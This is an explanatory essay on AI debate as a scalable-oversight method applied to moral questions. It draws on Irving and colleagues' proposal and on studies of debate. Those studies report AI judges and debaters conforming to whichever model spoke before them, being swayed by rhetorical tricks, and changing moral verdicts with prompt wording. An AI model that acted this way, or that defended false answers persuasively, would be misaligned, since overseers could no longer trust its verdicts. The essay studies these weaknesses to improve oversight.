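# When AI debates on moral questions reach different verdicts: what divergence shows under realism, Humean constructivism and relativism

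## What is an AI debate, and in what ways can its verdicts diverge?

An AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a judge decides which of them won. The judge may be a person or another AI system, often one weaker than the debaters. AI safety researchers study debate as a method of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Developers commonly train AI systems on human ratings of their outputs, but these ratings stop being useful when raters cannot tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a solution, because a person who cannot assess an answer may still be able to follow an argument about it if a second, equally strong system has an incentive to expose the flaws.

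Research on the proposal continues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to produce reward labels for models stronger than the judge, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers new rules with worst-case guarantees for a class of sufficiently stable problems. Most experiments, though, use questions with a known right answer. On a moral question, two judges may side with opposite debaters, or one judge may change sides after reading the same arguments in a different order, and there is no answer key to show whether anyone made a mistake.

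### How a debate runs

A debate's protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when and for how long, what the judge sees, and how the judge picks a winner. The simplest protocol Irving and colleagues propose has five steps.

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. Nothing stops them from giving the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner.
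5. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each system tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The verdict is the answer that the judge selects. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing judges that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". After training, a user can skip the debate and take the system's opening answer to a question.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way. The first system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches or the Alaskan summer. A single line is enough only if both sides argue well. If the first system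 had a better objection than the passport, it would have used it, so its failure to win on this line is evidence that it would have lost on the others too. Similarly, a novice who watches two professionals play one game of Go gets some evidence of which is stronger, even without being able to assess a single move.

All this rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both systems will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own). They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

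They also give a formal analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Let H be the judge, idealised as a fast algorithm that reads an exchange about a question q and returns yes or no. If one system makes a single statement x, the judge can settle whether any statement earns a yes, written ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent then replies y, the judge can settle whether some opening statement earns a yes whatever the reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length. Another example is counting the primes below some enormous number. One system states the total and the count for each half of the range. Its opponent picks a half where the count is false, and the first system must split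 that half in the same way. They continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a judge, H, with which best play gives the right answer. This choice matters for moral questions because the result of best play depends on H, and a different H may yield a different result. In the prime-counting debate, it is clear which H to choose because the last step is a primality test. The theorem does not show whether an argument about promises could end in a comparable test, which is a question in moral philosophy.

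### Why moral questions are harder to test

The 2018 paper includes one small experiment, with images of handwritten digits. Two systems see the whole image, and the judge, an image classifier, sees only the pixels they reveal. One system argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. Irving and colleagues could calculate both figures because every image is labelled with the correct digit.

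More recent experiments also rely on labels to tell whether debate improved a judge's verdicts. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without the labels, we could see that both judges had changed some of their verdicts, but we couldn't tell which judge had improved.

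Debate verdicts on moral questions are hard to score for accuracy because there is no answer key, not because the questions are controversial. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) put contested factual claims to judges with strong prior beliefs, and it could still report that, with debate, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy and AI judges playing human personas reached 78.5%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which deliberately uses subjective questions, notes a further consequence of having no key. In earlier experiments, a lying debater was the one who defended the answer marked wrong in the key. Without a key, that definition no longer applies, so it is no longer clear what it means to claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

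Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people want debate for problems with no other source of truth, since they would train directly on such a source if they had one. Without one, people cannot measure whether debate found the correct answer. Irving and Askell recommend starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, and they accept that the problem grows as the questions become more value-laden. Sometimes a partial standard is available. In one experiment they discuss, employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. No one knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not affect the decision, so one could test whether a few steps of debate weaken its influence.

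Irving and colleagues conceded that a person might trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions. They worried about whether arguments can lead people to give up "initially wrong moral sentiments". But calling a sentiment wrong assumes a standard, and philosophers disagree about where that standard comes from, or whether a single one applies to everybody.

### Ana's promise

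Suppose that Ana promised a dying friend that she would spend his savings on a memorial to him. He has since died, and she could give the money to famine relief instead. Two AI systems debate what she should do, one arguing for the memorial and the other for famine relief, and two judges, Ben and Chloe, read the transcript. Ben picks the memorial because he puts promises first, while Chloe picks famine relief because she puts welfare first. Neither has misread anything, and they agree about what the money would do in either place.

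Before asking which of them is right, one has to know what they were asked. "What should happen to the money?" could mean any of the following:

- What ought Ana to do?
- What ought the judge to do in Ana's place?
- What ought a group to adopt as its policy, say a hospice that must advise its volunteers about deathbed promises?

If Ben and Chloe have each answered the question about their own conduct, each has said what they themselves ought to do. Those claims are about different people, so showing that they conflict takes a further argument. If both have answered the question about Ana, they have said incompatible things about one person. The policy question differs from both because the hospice can give only one piece of advice and needs a way to choose it even if there is no moral truth to find. Two judges can also disagree just because they read a vaguely worded question differently,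 and clearer wording fixes that whatever one thinks about ethics.

How much disagreement is left after the drafting depends on what makes a moral claim true. Three views on this matter here.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values or judges. The philosopher Sharon Street, who argues against realism, similarly defines realism about value in general as the claim that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. If the truth about Ana's promise is independent in this way, Ben and Chloe cannot both be right about what she ought to do.

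Street's alternative is Humean constructivism. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo quotes her definition: a fact is a reason for an agent if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgments about reasons. What Ana has reason to do therefore follows from her own evaluative standpoint, which is the whole set of her values and her judgments about what counts as a reason for what. On this view, there are no values that every agent must share.

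The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines relativism as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgments is relative to the standards of a group or, in some versions, an individual. Under agent relativism, the relevant standards are those of the person who acts, here Ana. Under appraiser relativism, the more common position, they are those of the person who judges the act, so Ben's verdict is assessed by his standards and Chloe's by hers.

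### Disagreement after ideal reflection

Irving and Askell expect that people and cultures would still disagree about which actions are good or bad even if everyone had all the knowledge in the world, had their biases pointed out to them, and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call the result of such thinking reflective equilibrium, and debate is an attempt to approximate it.

In a footnote, they set aside the question of whether anything is good in an objective and universal sense because, whatever the right philosophical view of it, this kind of goodness is not yet available as something to train for. Their target is what people want, and mostly what one individual wants, because that is hard enough. If the aim is the answer a given judge would reach on full reflection, a debate before Ben and a debate before Chloe could both succeed and still end in opposite verdicts.

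For cases like this they propose caution. A system that recognises that a question depends on disagreement between people can look for an action that is reasonable on either side's view, or return the question to people for more deliberation. They admit that this is not always possible, because a driver whose brakes have failed must quickly swerve one way or the other. For long-term safety, however, they think inaction is usually a safe fallback, if not always the best choice. Ana's case shows a limit of this advice. Waiting favours one side, because the memorial can be built next year but people are hungry now. The proposal also needs a system that can tell whether a question depends on a difference in values or one judge has just lost track of the argument.

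### Changing one thing at a time

We can treat the verdict as a function V(q, j, o, r) of the question q, the judge j, the order o in which the judge reads the arguments, and the repeat r (the judge's first time seeing the debate, second time, and so on). The text of the arguments stays fixed. *Repeat noise* is how often the verdict changes when the same judge sees the same debate again. *Order-sensitivity* is how often it changes when only the order of the arguments changes, and *judge-sensitivity* is how often it changes when only the judge does.

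Changing the judge or the order always means taking a new reading, so the raw figures for judge-sensitivity and order-sensitivity include repeat noise. Suppose that on one transcript Ben picks the memorial with probability b and Chloe with probability c, and that all readings are independent. Two readings by Ben then differ with probability 2b(1 − b), and two by Chloe with probability 2c(1 − c). A reading by Ben and one by Chloe differ with probability b(1 − c) + c(1 − b). Subtracting the average of the two repeat-noise figures from this leaves (b − c)².

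If b is 0.9 and c is 0.2, the judges differ 74% of the time, average repeat noise is 25%, and the excess is 49%. If both judges toss coins, they differ half the time, but the excess is zero, so there is no difference between Ben and Chloe to explain. The same subtraction works for order, with b and c as Ben's probabilities of picking the memorial when he reads its defender first and last. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) does this in a related field, where AI judges compare two models' answers. It holds the answers fixed, varies the judge, and reports each change as an excess over test-retest disagreement. The baseline is harder to get with human judges, because a person who reads a transcript twice remembers the first verdict.

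Speaking order can also affect a judge's verdicts without the judge consistently favouring whoever speaks first. A judge might favour the first speaker on half the questions and the second speaker on the rest, and so show no overall lean even though order decides every case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reordering changed AI judges' decisions in legal disputes more than a consistent lean could explain. Order also affected the accuracy of the human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

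The protocol determines how cleanly an experimenter can measure the effect of reading order. In a sequential debate, the second speaker writes after seeing the first speaker's argument from the same round. If the other system goes first, the arguments themselves change, so a new verdict may be due to the new text rather than the order of reading. In a simultaneous debate, neither system sees the other's contribution from that round before writing, so the experimenter can swap the two texts within a round without changing a word. The choice of protocol also affects debates on moral questions. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran both kinds of debate on everyday dilemmas. The models both debated and gave the verdicts, and some showed strong order effects when they spoke in turn.

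Irving and colleagues would count the method as an outright failure if each new statement still swung the judge to the other side at the end of a debate. An experimenter can check for this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. Ben and Chloe would pass that check, because each could settle early and firmly, though on opposite answers.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives a countermeasure for each kind of variation in ordinary evaluation work: repeated trials for repeat noise, random positions for order effects, and a panel of judges for dependence on any one judge. The first two carry over to moral debates fairly easily. A panel would help if Ben and Chloe were imperfect judges of the same fact, but if each is correctly reporting what follows from a different standpoint, a majority vote among them and a third judge reflects only who happened to be on the panel.

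## How much do verdicts change with the judge and with the order of argument?

Pairs of AI models judging the same everyday moral dilemma disagree about who is at fault roughly a quarter to a half of the time. Changing which model speaks first can more than double the share of debates that end in immediate agreement. These figures come from only a few studies, and none changes only the judge, then only the order, on a fixed set of moral debates. Each study covers part of the question, usually with other factors affecting the result.

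### How often two models disagree about the same story

Much of the data comes from a Reddit community called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict they were in and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers answer with one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information to judge.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave 2,939 of these stories to four models, with no debate. They ran each story three times to measure how often a model's verdict changes by chance. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, giving the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of stories, and DeepSeek V3 was the least, at 86.6%. On average, a model's own verdicts differed on 8.3% of stories, while two different models disagreed on 29.2%. Subtracting the full 8.3% still leaves about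 21 percentage points, so most of the disagreement between models isn't due to chance.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran the largest study of debate on moral questions, with more than 30,000 debates. They picked the 1,000 stories on which Reddit commenters disagreed most. In the first round of a simultaneous debate, the models judged each story separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66.1% of the stories in that round, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 53.6%, and Claude and Gemini on 53.0%.

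Much of this disagreement is systematic. GPT-4.1 blamed the other party in about 80% of first rounds and the narrator alone in about 4%, while Gemini blamed the narrator alone in about a third. The difference could reflect different values, or just a general leniency towards whoever is telling the story, which would be a bias on almost any view of ethics.

Verdicts also change with the prompt. When each model judged the same stories alone, with no mention of a debate partner, its verdicts matched the ones it had given in the first round of a debate about 86% of the time for GPT-4.1, 75% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. For Gemini, the new prompt, together with some random variation between runs, changed the verdict about as often as replacing Gemini with another model did.

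### What happens when the models debate

With no separate judge, two or three models each give a verdict and explain it, read the others' explanations, and continue until they agree or have finished four rounds. They are told to put finding the correct verdict first and not to switch just to reach a consensus.

In simultaneous debates, most of the initial disagreement disappeared. Only 9.4% of the debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended without a consensus, compared with 11.5% for Claude and Gemini and 17.4% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. But in debates with GPT-4.1, the other model made most of the changes, so the consensus was usually GPT-4.1's initial verdict. Of the 339 stories on which Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed, Claude changed its verdict on 282 and GPT-4.1 on 31. In 1,000 debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six and Gemini in 412.

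The pattern reversed when the models spoke in turn. When Claude went first, nearly 90% of its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in the first round, because GPT-4.1 agreed with what it had just read. When GPT-4.1 went first, only 40% did. Gemini also agreed in the first round in roughly 90% of the debates where it went second.

The natural baseline for both figures is the 66% agreement between Claude and GPT-4.1 when neither could see the other's answer. The 90% is well above it, which fits a model that tends to go along with the previous speaker. The 40% is harder to explain, because the rate should have stayed near 66% if Claude had ignored GPT-4.1's answer. Perhaps reading GPT-4.1's verdict made Claude less likely to agree with it, or perhaps the instructions for speaking in turn changed one model's verdicts. The results are consistent with either explanation.

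When three models spoke in turn, they reached a consensus in almost every debate, but the speaking order affected which verdict they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the models ended up blaming the other party in more than 70% of the debates. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The goal given to the debaters also affects how often they reach a consensus. Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to prioritise convincing their opponent, which is closer to the competitive game in the original proposal. With this instruction, the share of simultaneous debates without a consensus rose from 9.4% to 18.4% for Claude and GPT-4.1, and from 17.4% to 23.9% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

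### Inertia and conformity

To summarise these patterns, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model with two main ingredients. *Inertia* is a debater's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and *conformity* is its tendency to give verdicts that others have already given. For debater m and dilemma d, each possible verdict v gets a score:

score(v) = θ(m, v) + φ(d, v) + α(m) · [v was m's last verdict] + γ_prev(m) · n_prev(v) + γ_within(m) · n_within(v)

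Here θ is the debater's general tendency to give a verdict, and φ is how strongly the dilemma itself favours that verdict. The term in square brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not. The last two terms count how often other debaters have given the verdict in previous rounds and earlier in the current round. A higher score means the debater is more likely to give that verdict. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

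| Debater | Inertia: repeating its own last verdict | Conformity: per matching verdict in earlier rounds | Conformity: per matching verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 has a 50% chance of blaming the narrator. If one other model has just blamed the narrator in the same round, GPT-4.1's odds of doing so rise from 1:1 to 9.2:1, or a chance of about 90%. Claude's chance would rise from 50% to about 51%.

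The gap between 9.20 and 1.30 for GPT-4.1 is the most informative result in the table. In both cases GPT-4.1 reads another model's verdict and reasons. The difference is whether it reads them before or after giving its own verdict in that round. If the quality of the reasons mostly determined its verdicts, the timing shouldn't matter nearly this much. This is fairly good evidence that the protocol, rather than the arguments, determined many of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

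Inertia is more ambiguous. The equation has a term for each model's general preferences and a term for each dilemma, but none for a particular model's view of a particular dilemma. If GPT-4.1 gives a lot of weight to personal autonomy, for example, and a dilemma is mainly about autonomy, the model may reach the same verdict in every round for the same good reason, and the equation will count this as inertia. A high figure could therefore mean that a model is ignoring the arguments, or that it has a stable evaluative standpoint and is applying it properly.

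Some evidence suggests that the models weigh values differently. The researchers used another AI model to list up to five values in each explanation, and measured overlap as the number of values two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was 0.42 to 0.48 when the debaters agreed on the verdict and 0.27 to 0.32 when they disagreed. GPT-4.1's explanations cited autonomy and honest communication more often, while Claude's and Gemini's put more emphasis on empathetic dialogue. I would be cautious with this evidence because a human's lists overlapped with the AI model's by only 0.53, and a debater that has already settled on a verdict may choose values to fit it.

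Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so we can't separate the effects of order from random variation between runs. They also note that newer models with built-in reasoning have overtaken the ones they tested. The patterns don't hold for every model of that period either. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1 but tended, if anything, to move away from verdicts given earlier in the same round.

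### What a single fixed judge can measure

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* is closer to the original proposal because a separate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided every debate. The researchers started with 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which none of the four debating models changed its view when they reworded the question. Every pair of models debated each of these questions, both in turn and simultaneously.

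In the sequential debates, the second speaker had a clear advantage. The judge decided 290 debates for each of the six pairs of models, so if speaking order had no effect, the second speaker should have won about 145. It won significantly more in every pair except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The obvious explanation is that the second speaker can reply to the first speaker's argument in the same round and also has the last word.

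However, some of the second speaker's advantage may come from how the sides were chosen and not from the order. The first speaker always chose which side to defend, after reading a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own beliefs. The models often switched to the side that this imaginary judge would like. The real judge had no such outlook and was told to be objective, so the first speaker may often have chosen the side that was harder to defend. The simultaneous debates avoid this problem, and the researchers showed the judge each one in both orders. But they averaged the debaters' scores over the two orders, which reduces the effect of order on the scores and leaves us unable to tell how often the verdict flipped.

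The judge was also quite consistent. On a typical question, it picked the same side in 85.9% of the sequential debates and 84.5% of the simultaneous ones, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. The lowest possible figure is 50%, an even split. At these rates, two randomly chosen debates on the same question would end in different verdicts at most about a quarter of the time. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, in which case the debates often made little difference to the result.

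None of this measures judge-sensitivity, because the judge never changes. Suppose Ben picks the memorial in every debate about Ana's promise. Replacing him with Chloe would change every verdict if she always picks famine relief, and none if she always picks the memorial too. An experiment with only Ben would produce the same data in both cases. It could measure his repeat noise and order-sensitivity, but measuring judge-sensitivity requires at least one more judge reading the same transcripts.

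### Wording and position without a debate

AI models' answers to moral questions, including the verdicts they give as judges, depend on how the question is asked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this by rewriting their Reddit stories while trying to keep the moral conflict the same. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which they regard as within the range of variation from rerunning the same story. That is reasonable for the four models combined, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 7.3% of the edited stories, compared with 3.9% on reruns.

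Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, altering 24.3% of verdicts. This rewrite also removed the community's jargon and reworded the final question, so the narrator's perspective may not explain the whole effect. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited stories, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Models designed to reason at length before answering were not much steadier, with 19.4% of their verdicts changing when the researchers changed how they asked for them.

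Rewriting the story changed the verdict 54.0% of the time when a model had originally found nobody at fault, but only 8.9% of the time when it had blamed the other party. In one story, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine asks whether he was wrong to question her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a sentence in which he insists he did nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him. This isn't obviously a mistake, since a lack of self-doubt might be relevant to whether someone behaved badly. A move from "nobody" to "everybody" after a change in the prompt is much harder to defend.

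Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates several of these effects in ten newer models, using 20 well-known dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A model's "yes" might reflect a moral view, a bias towards the word "yes", or a bias towards whichever option is listed first. To distinguish these, Huang asks both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" and lists the options in both orders.

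Suppose a model must decide whether to break a moral rule for the greater good. Let p₊ be the probability that it supports breaking the rule when that means answering "yes", and p₋ the probability when that means answering "no". Then p₊ − p₋ measures how far the answer format biases the model towards "yes", and p₊ + p₋ − 1 measures its underlying lean towards breaking the rule. For example, if p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.9, the format biases the model towards "no" by 0.6, and the model has a slight underlying lean of 0.2 towards breaking the rule.

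Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", where 1 is the maximum. The word itself accounted for 0.70 and its position on the page for 0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on this test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna strongly favoured the affirmative verdict (0.42), whatever its label or position. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one of these biases, although all were small for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

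The usual remedy for order effects in debate is to swap the two sides and average the results. This would remove a preference for the first or last position but not a preference for affirmative verdicts, so a debater defending "yes, Ana should keep her promise" might keep an unfair advantage in both orders. Huang's results suggest having models state their decisions in their own words and a second model classify them. Answers collected this way correlated well with ratings on a numerical scale (a median of 0.87). Even after removing the effects of format, some models had stable views that differed from the rest. The study included no debates, so researchers would still need to test whether the same biases persist when a judge reads a long transcript.

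### Comparison with questions of fact

If a factual question has two possible answers and two judges choose different ones, exactly one judge is wrong. Factual debates can therefore show what divergence looks like when we know it involves error.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 100 narrow questions about science and technology, with 507 human participants across its experiments. The researchers grouped people by whether their belief about the wider topic was true or false. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will probably misjudge American policy on them in the 1970s. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

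AI judges responded differently to the same debates. When the judges weren't told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other versions, the prompt gave the judge a true or false belief about the topic. With a true belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after the debate. With a false belief, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

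The two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 must therefore have disagreed on at least 78% of the questions before the debate and at least 85% after it. Without an answer key, they would look like Ben and Chloe, two steady judges who start from different points, read the same arguments and end up further apart. Here we know that one version is nearly always wrong, so stable disagreement that survives a debate is not enough to show a difference in values. The effect of debate also depends on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%.

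*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* applied a similar design to claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Even with debate, the human judges got about three in ten verdicts wrong. People's values may well influence what they believe about vaccines or the climate, but this doesn't make both sides right about the facts.

Discussion among judges can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tested a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different starting beliefs. When the panel discussed its answers after the debate, judges in the minority changed theirs 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the accuracy of the panel's decision fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

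Style can move human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. The researchers had selected these debates because the tricks swayed at least one AI judge.

### Judges with assigned values

The most direct way to find out whether values cause divergence is to use judges whose values we know. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) comes closest to this. Two AI debaters, an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist", argued about whether free will exists. A third AI system judged each exchange under one of three settings: logic only, ethics only, or an equal mix of the two. The ethics was deontological, centred on duties and respect for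 people's autonomy. Each setting had ten debates.

The judge gives each side a score for logic and a score for ethics, and combines them:

combined score = w_L · logic + w_E · ethics, where w_L + w_E = 1

A side wins an exchange if its combined score is far enough ahead. Otherwise, the exchange is unresolved. In one exchange, the Empiricist claimed that the unpredictable part of people's brain activity was only measurement noise, and the Supernaturalist asked how anyone could know that. The judge gave the Empiricist 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, and the Supernaturalist 0.6 and 0.5. If logic and ethics are weighted equally, the two sides tie at 0.55. The Empiricist wins if only logic counts, and the Supernaturalist would be ahead if only ethics counted. Over whole debates, the Empiricist also did better under the logic-only and mixed settings, and won all ten debates under the mixed one.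 The Supernaturalist did better when only ethics counted.

So changing a judge's values can reverse the result of a debate, but the reversal may not be legitimate. The judge marked the Empiricist down because denying free will undermines human autonomy. Whether free will exists is not a moral question, and a conclusion can be unwelcome and still be true. If Chloe decided that Ana had never made a promise, because then the money could go to famine relief, her values would have caused her to make a mistake about what happened, and we wouldn't say that she was judging correctly from her own standpoint.

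The experiment also doesn't isolate the judge's effect on the verdict. Giovannelli and Kent ran new debates for each setting, and the debaters revised their positions in response to the judge's rulings, so the arguments changed along with the judge. Giovannelli and Kent used the same underlying model throughout and did not test whether the order of the arguments affected the verdict.

No published study appears to have given judges with known values the same moral debates while also varying the order in which they read the arguments. The Reddit experiments used moral questions, but nobody set or independently measured the judges' values beforehand. Giovannelli and Kent set the judges' values, but tested their effect on a question about metaphysics.

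## If moral truth is the same for everyone, must reliable debates agree?

They must agree most of the time, but only if "reliable" means that the judges usually find the truth. Moral realism alone doesn't guarantee this. It is a view about what is true, and it leaves open how well anyone can work out the truth. To predict how often two judges will reach the same verdict, a realist needs some further assumptions:

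1. The question has exactly one correct answer, whoever is judging.
2. Both judges are answering that question.
3. Each judge, using the debate protocol, usually gives the correct answer.
4. So the two judges usually give the same answer.

The conclusion follows, and we can quantify "usually". When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. If Ben and Chloe are each right about 95% of moral questions, they will disagree on at most 10%.

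The first premise is stronger than realism. Enoch (2009), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, defends the view that some moral truths are perfectly objective, but doesn't claim that all are. He also limits himself to "thin" judgments, such as that an act is wrong, and sets aside "thick" concepts like cruelty or courage, which mix description with evaluation. The Reddit verdicts are about who is being an asshole, which looks like a thick concept. A realist could think there is an objective fact about whether slavery is wrong, but not about whether someone was an asshole for skipping a cousin's wedding.

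The second premise fails if Ben and Chloe mean different things by "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the realist Richard Boyd, who insists that people using "good" in moral contexts are all talking about a single objective property. But when two people apply a word very differently, they may not be referring to the same property. *Normative realism* examines whether realists can explain how such speakers could be talking about the same thing without assuming that they would ideally come to agree. We can't assume that here, because we are trying to find out whether judges would come to agree.

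The third premise is what matters to someone testing a debate protocol. If a realist holds the first two fixed, disagreement between judges is evidence against the third.

### How much accuracy disagreement rules out

Suppose that two judges answer the same N questions and disagree on a share d of them. Each question where they agree yields two correct verdicts or none, and each question where they disagree yields at most one. The number of correct verdicts is therefore at most 2(1 − d)N + dN, which is (2 − d)N. The judges gave 2N verdicts between them, so

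average accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed on 46.4% of the dilemmas in the first round of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates. If every dilemma has one correct verdict, the two models' average accuracy was at most 76.8%.

This is an upper limit on the two models' average accuracy, not an estimate of it. They would reach it only if both were right whenever they agreed and one was right whenever they disagreed. With five verdicts to choose from, both could easily be wrong. Because the limit applies only to the average, one model could have been right about all 1,000 stories and the other about 536. The stories were also unusually divisive, so the figure doesn't carry over to ordinary dilemmas.

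After up to four rounds of debate, the two models still disagreed on 17.4% of the stories, which raises the ceiling to 91.3%. Their actual accuracy may not have risen, because the verdicts Gemini adopted from GPT-4.1 may have been no better than its original ones.

For yes-or-no questions we can get an actual estimate, but only with stronger assumptions. Suppose that each judge is right with the same probability p on every question, and that their errors are independent. They disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, which can happen in two ways:

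d = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 ± √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If the judges disagree on 32% of questions, the square root is 0.6 and p is either 0.8 or 0.2. We can't tell which from the formula, because two judges who are each right 80% of the time disagree as often as two who are each right 20% of the time. With factual questions, an experimenter could find out which by adding a few items with known answers. The nearest moral equivalent would be claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as that pain is bad or that parents should look after their children. But a judge who gets those right could still do badly on Ana's promise.

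It is also doubtful that the judges' errors are independent, since AI models learn from much of the same text. If the errors have correlation ρ, the formula becomes d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.3 and the judges do better than chance, 32% disagreement implies an accuracy of about 65%, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

### Does a disagreement mean that somebody reasoned badly?

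The ceiling only counts false verdicts, and a judge might give one even after reading carefully and reasoning well, just as a competent doctor sometimes makes the wrong diagnosis from misleading symptoms. In his 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity*, the philosopher Crispin Wright proposed a more demanding condition called cognitive command. A subject meets this condition if any disagreement about it, apart from some excusable cases, must involve a cognitive shortcoming on at least one side, such as missing evidence or faulty logic.

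Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, compares judgment to photography. If two photographs of the same scene are incompatible, one of the cameras was faulty or misused. A realist who thinks that moral judgments record independent facts in a similar way must attribute every moral disagreement to a defect, either in how somebody reached their view or in the person.

The main exception is vagueness. Two people can disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald without either having missed anything. *On Being in a Quandary* (Wright 2001) describes another source of blameless disagreement: people differ in how probable a claim must be before they accept it. Say Ben and Chloe both think it 70% likely that a charity will deliver the food it promises. If Ben needs 80% to believe a claim and Chloe needs 60%, she will believe that the charity will deliver and he won't. An experimenter can deal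 with this by asking judges for probabilities.

In *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, Wright (1994) answers Timothy Williamson's objection that cognitive command is too easy to satisfy. If having a false belief counts as a cognitive shortcoming, then every subject matter with true and false statements satisfies cognitive command automatically. To avoid this, the shortcoming has to be distinct from the false belief, as a scratched lens is distinct from the bad photograph. Likewise, in a debate experiment, saying that Ben made a mistake because he chose the memorial, and the memorial is the wrong answer, doesn't explain anything about how Ben judges.

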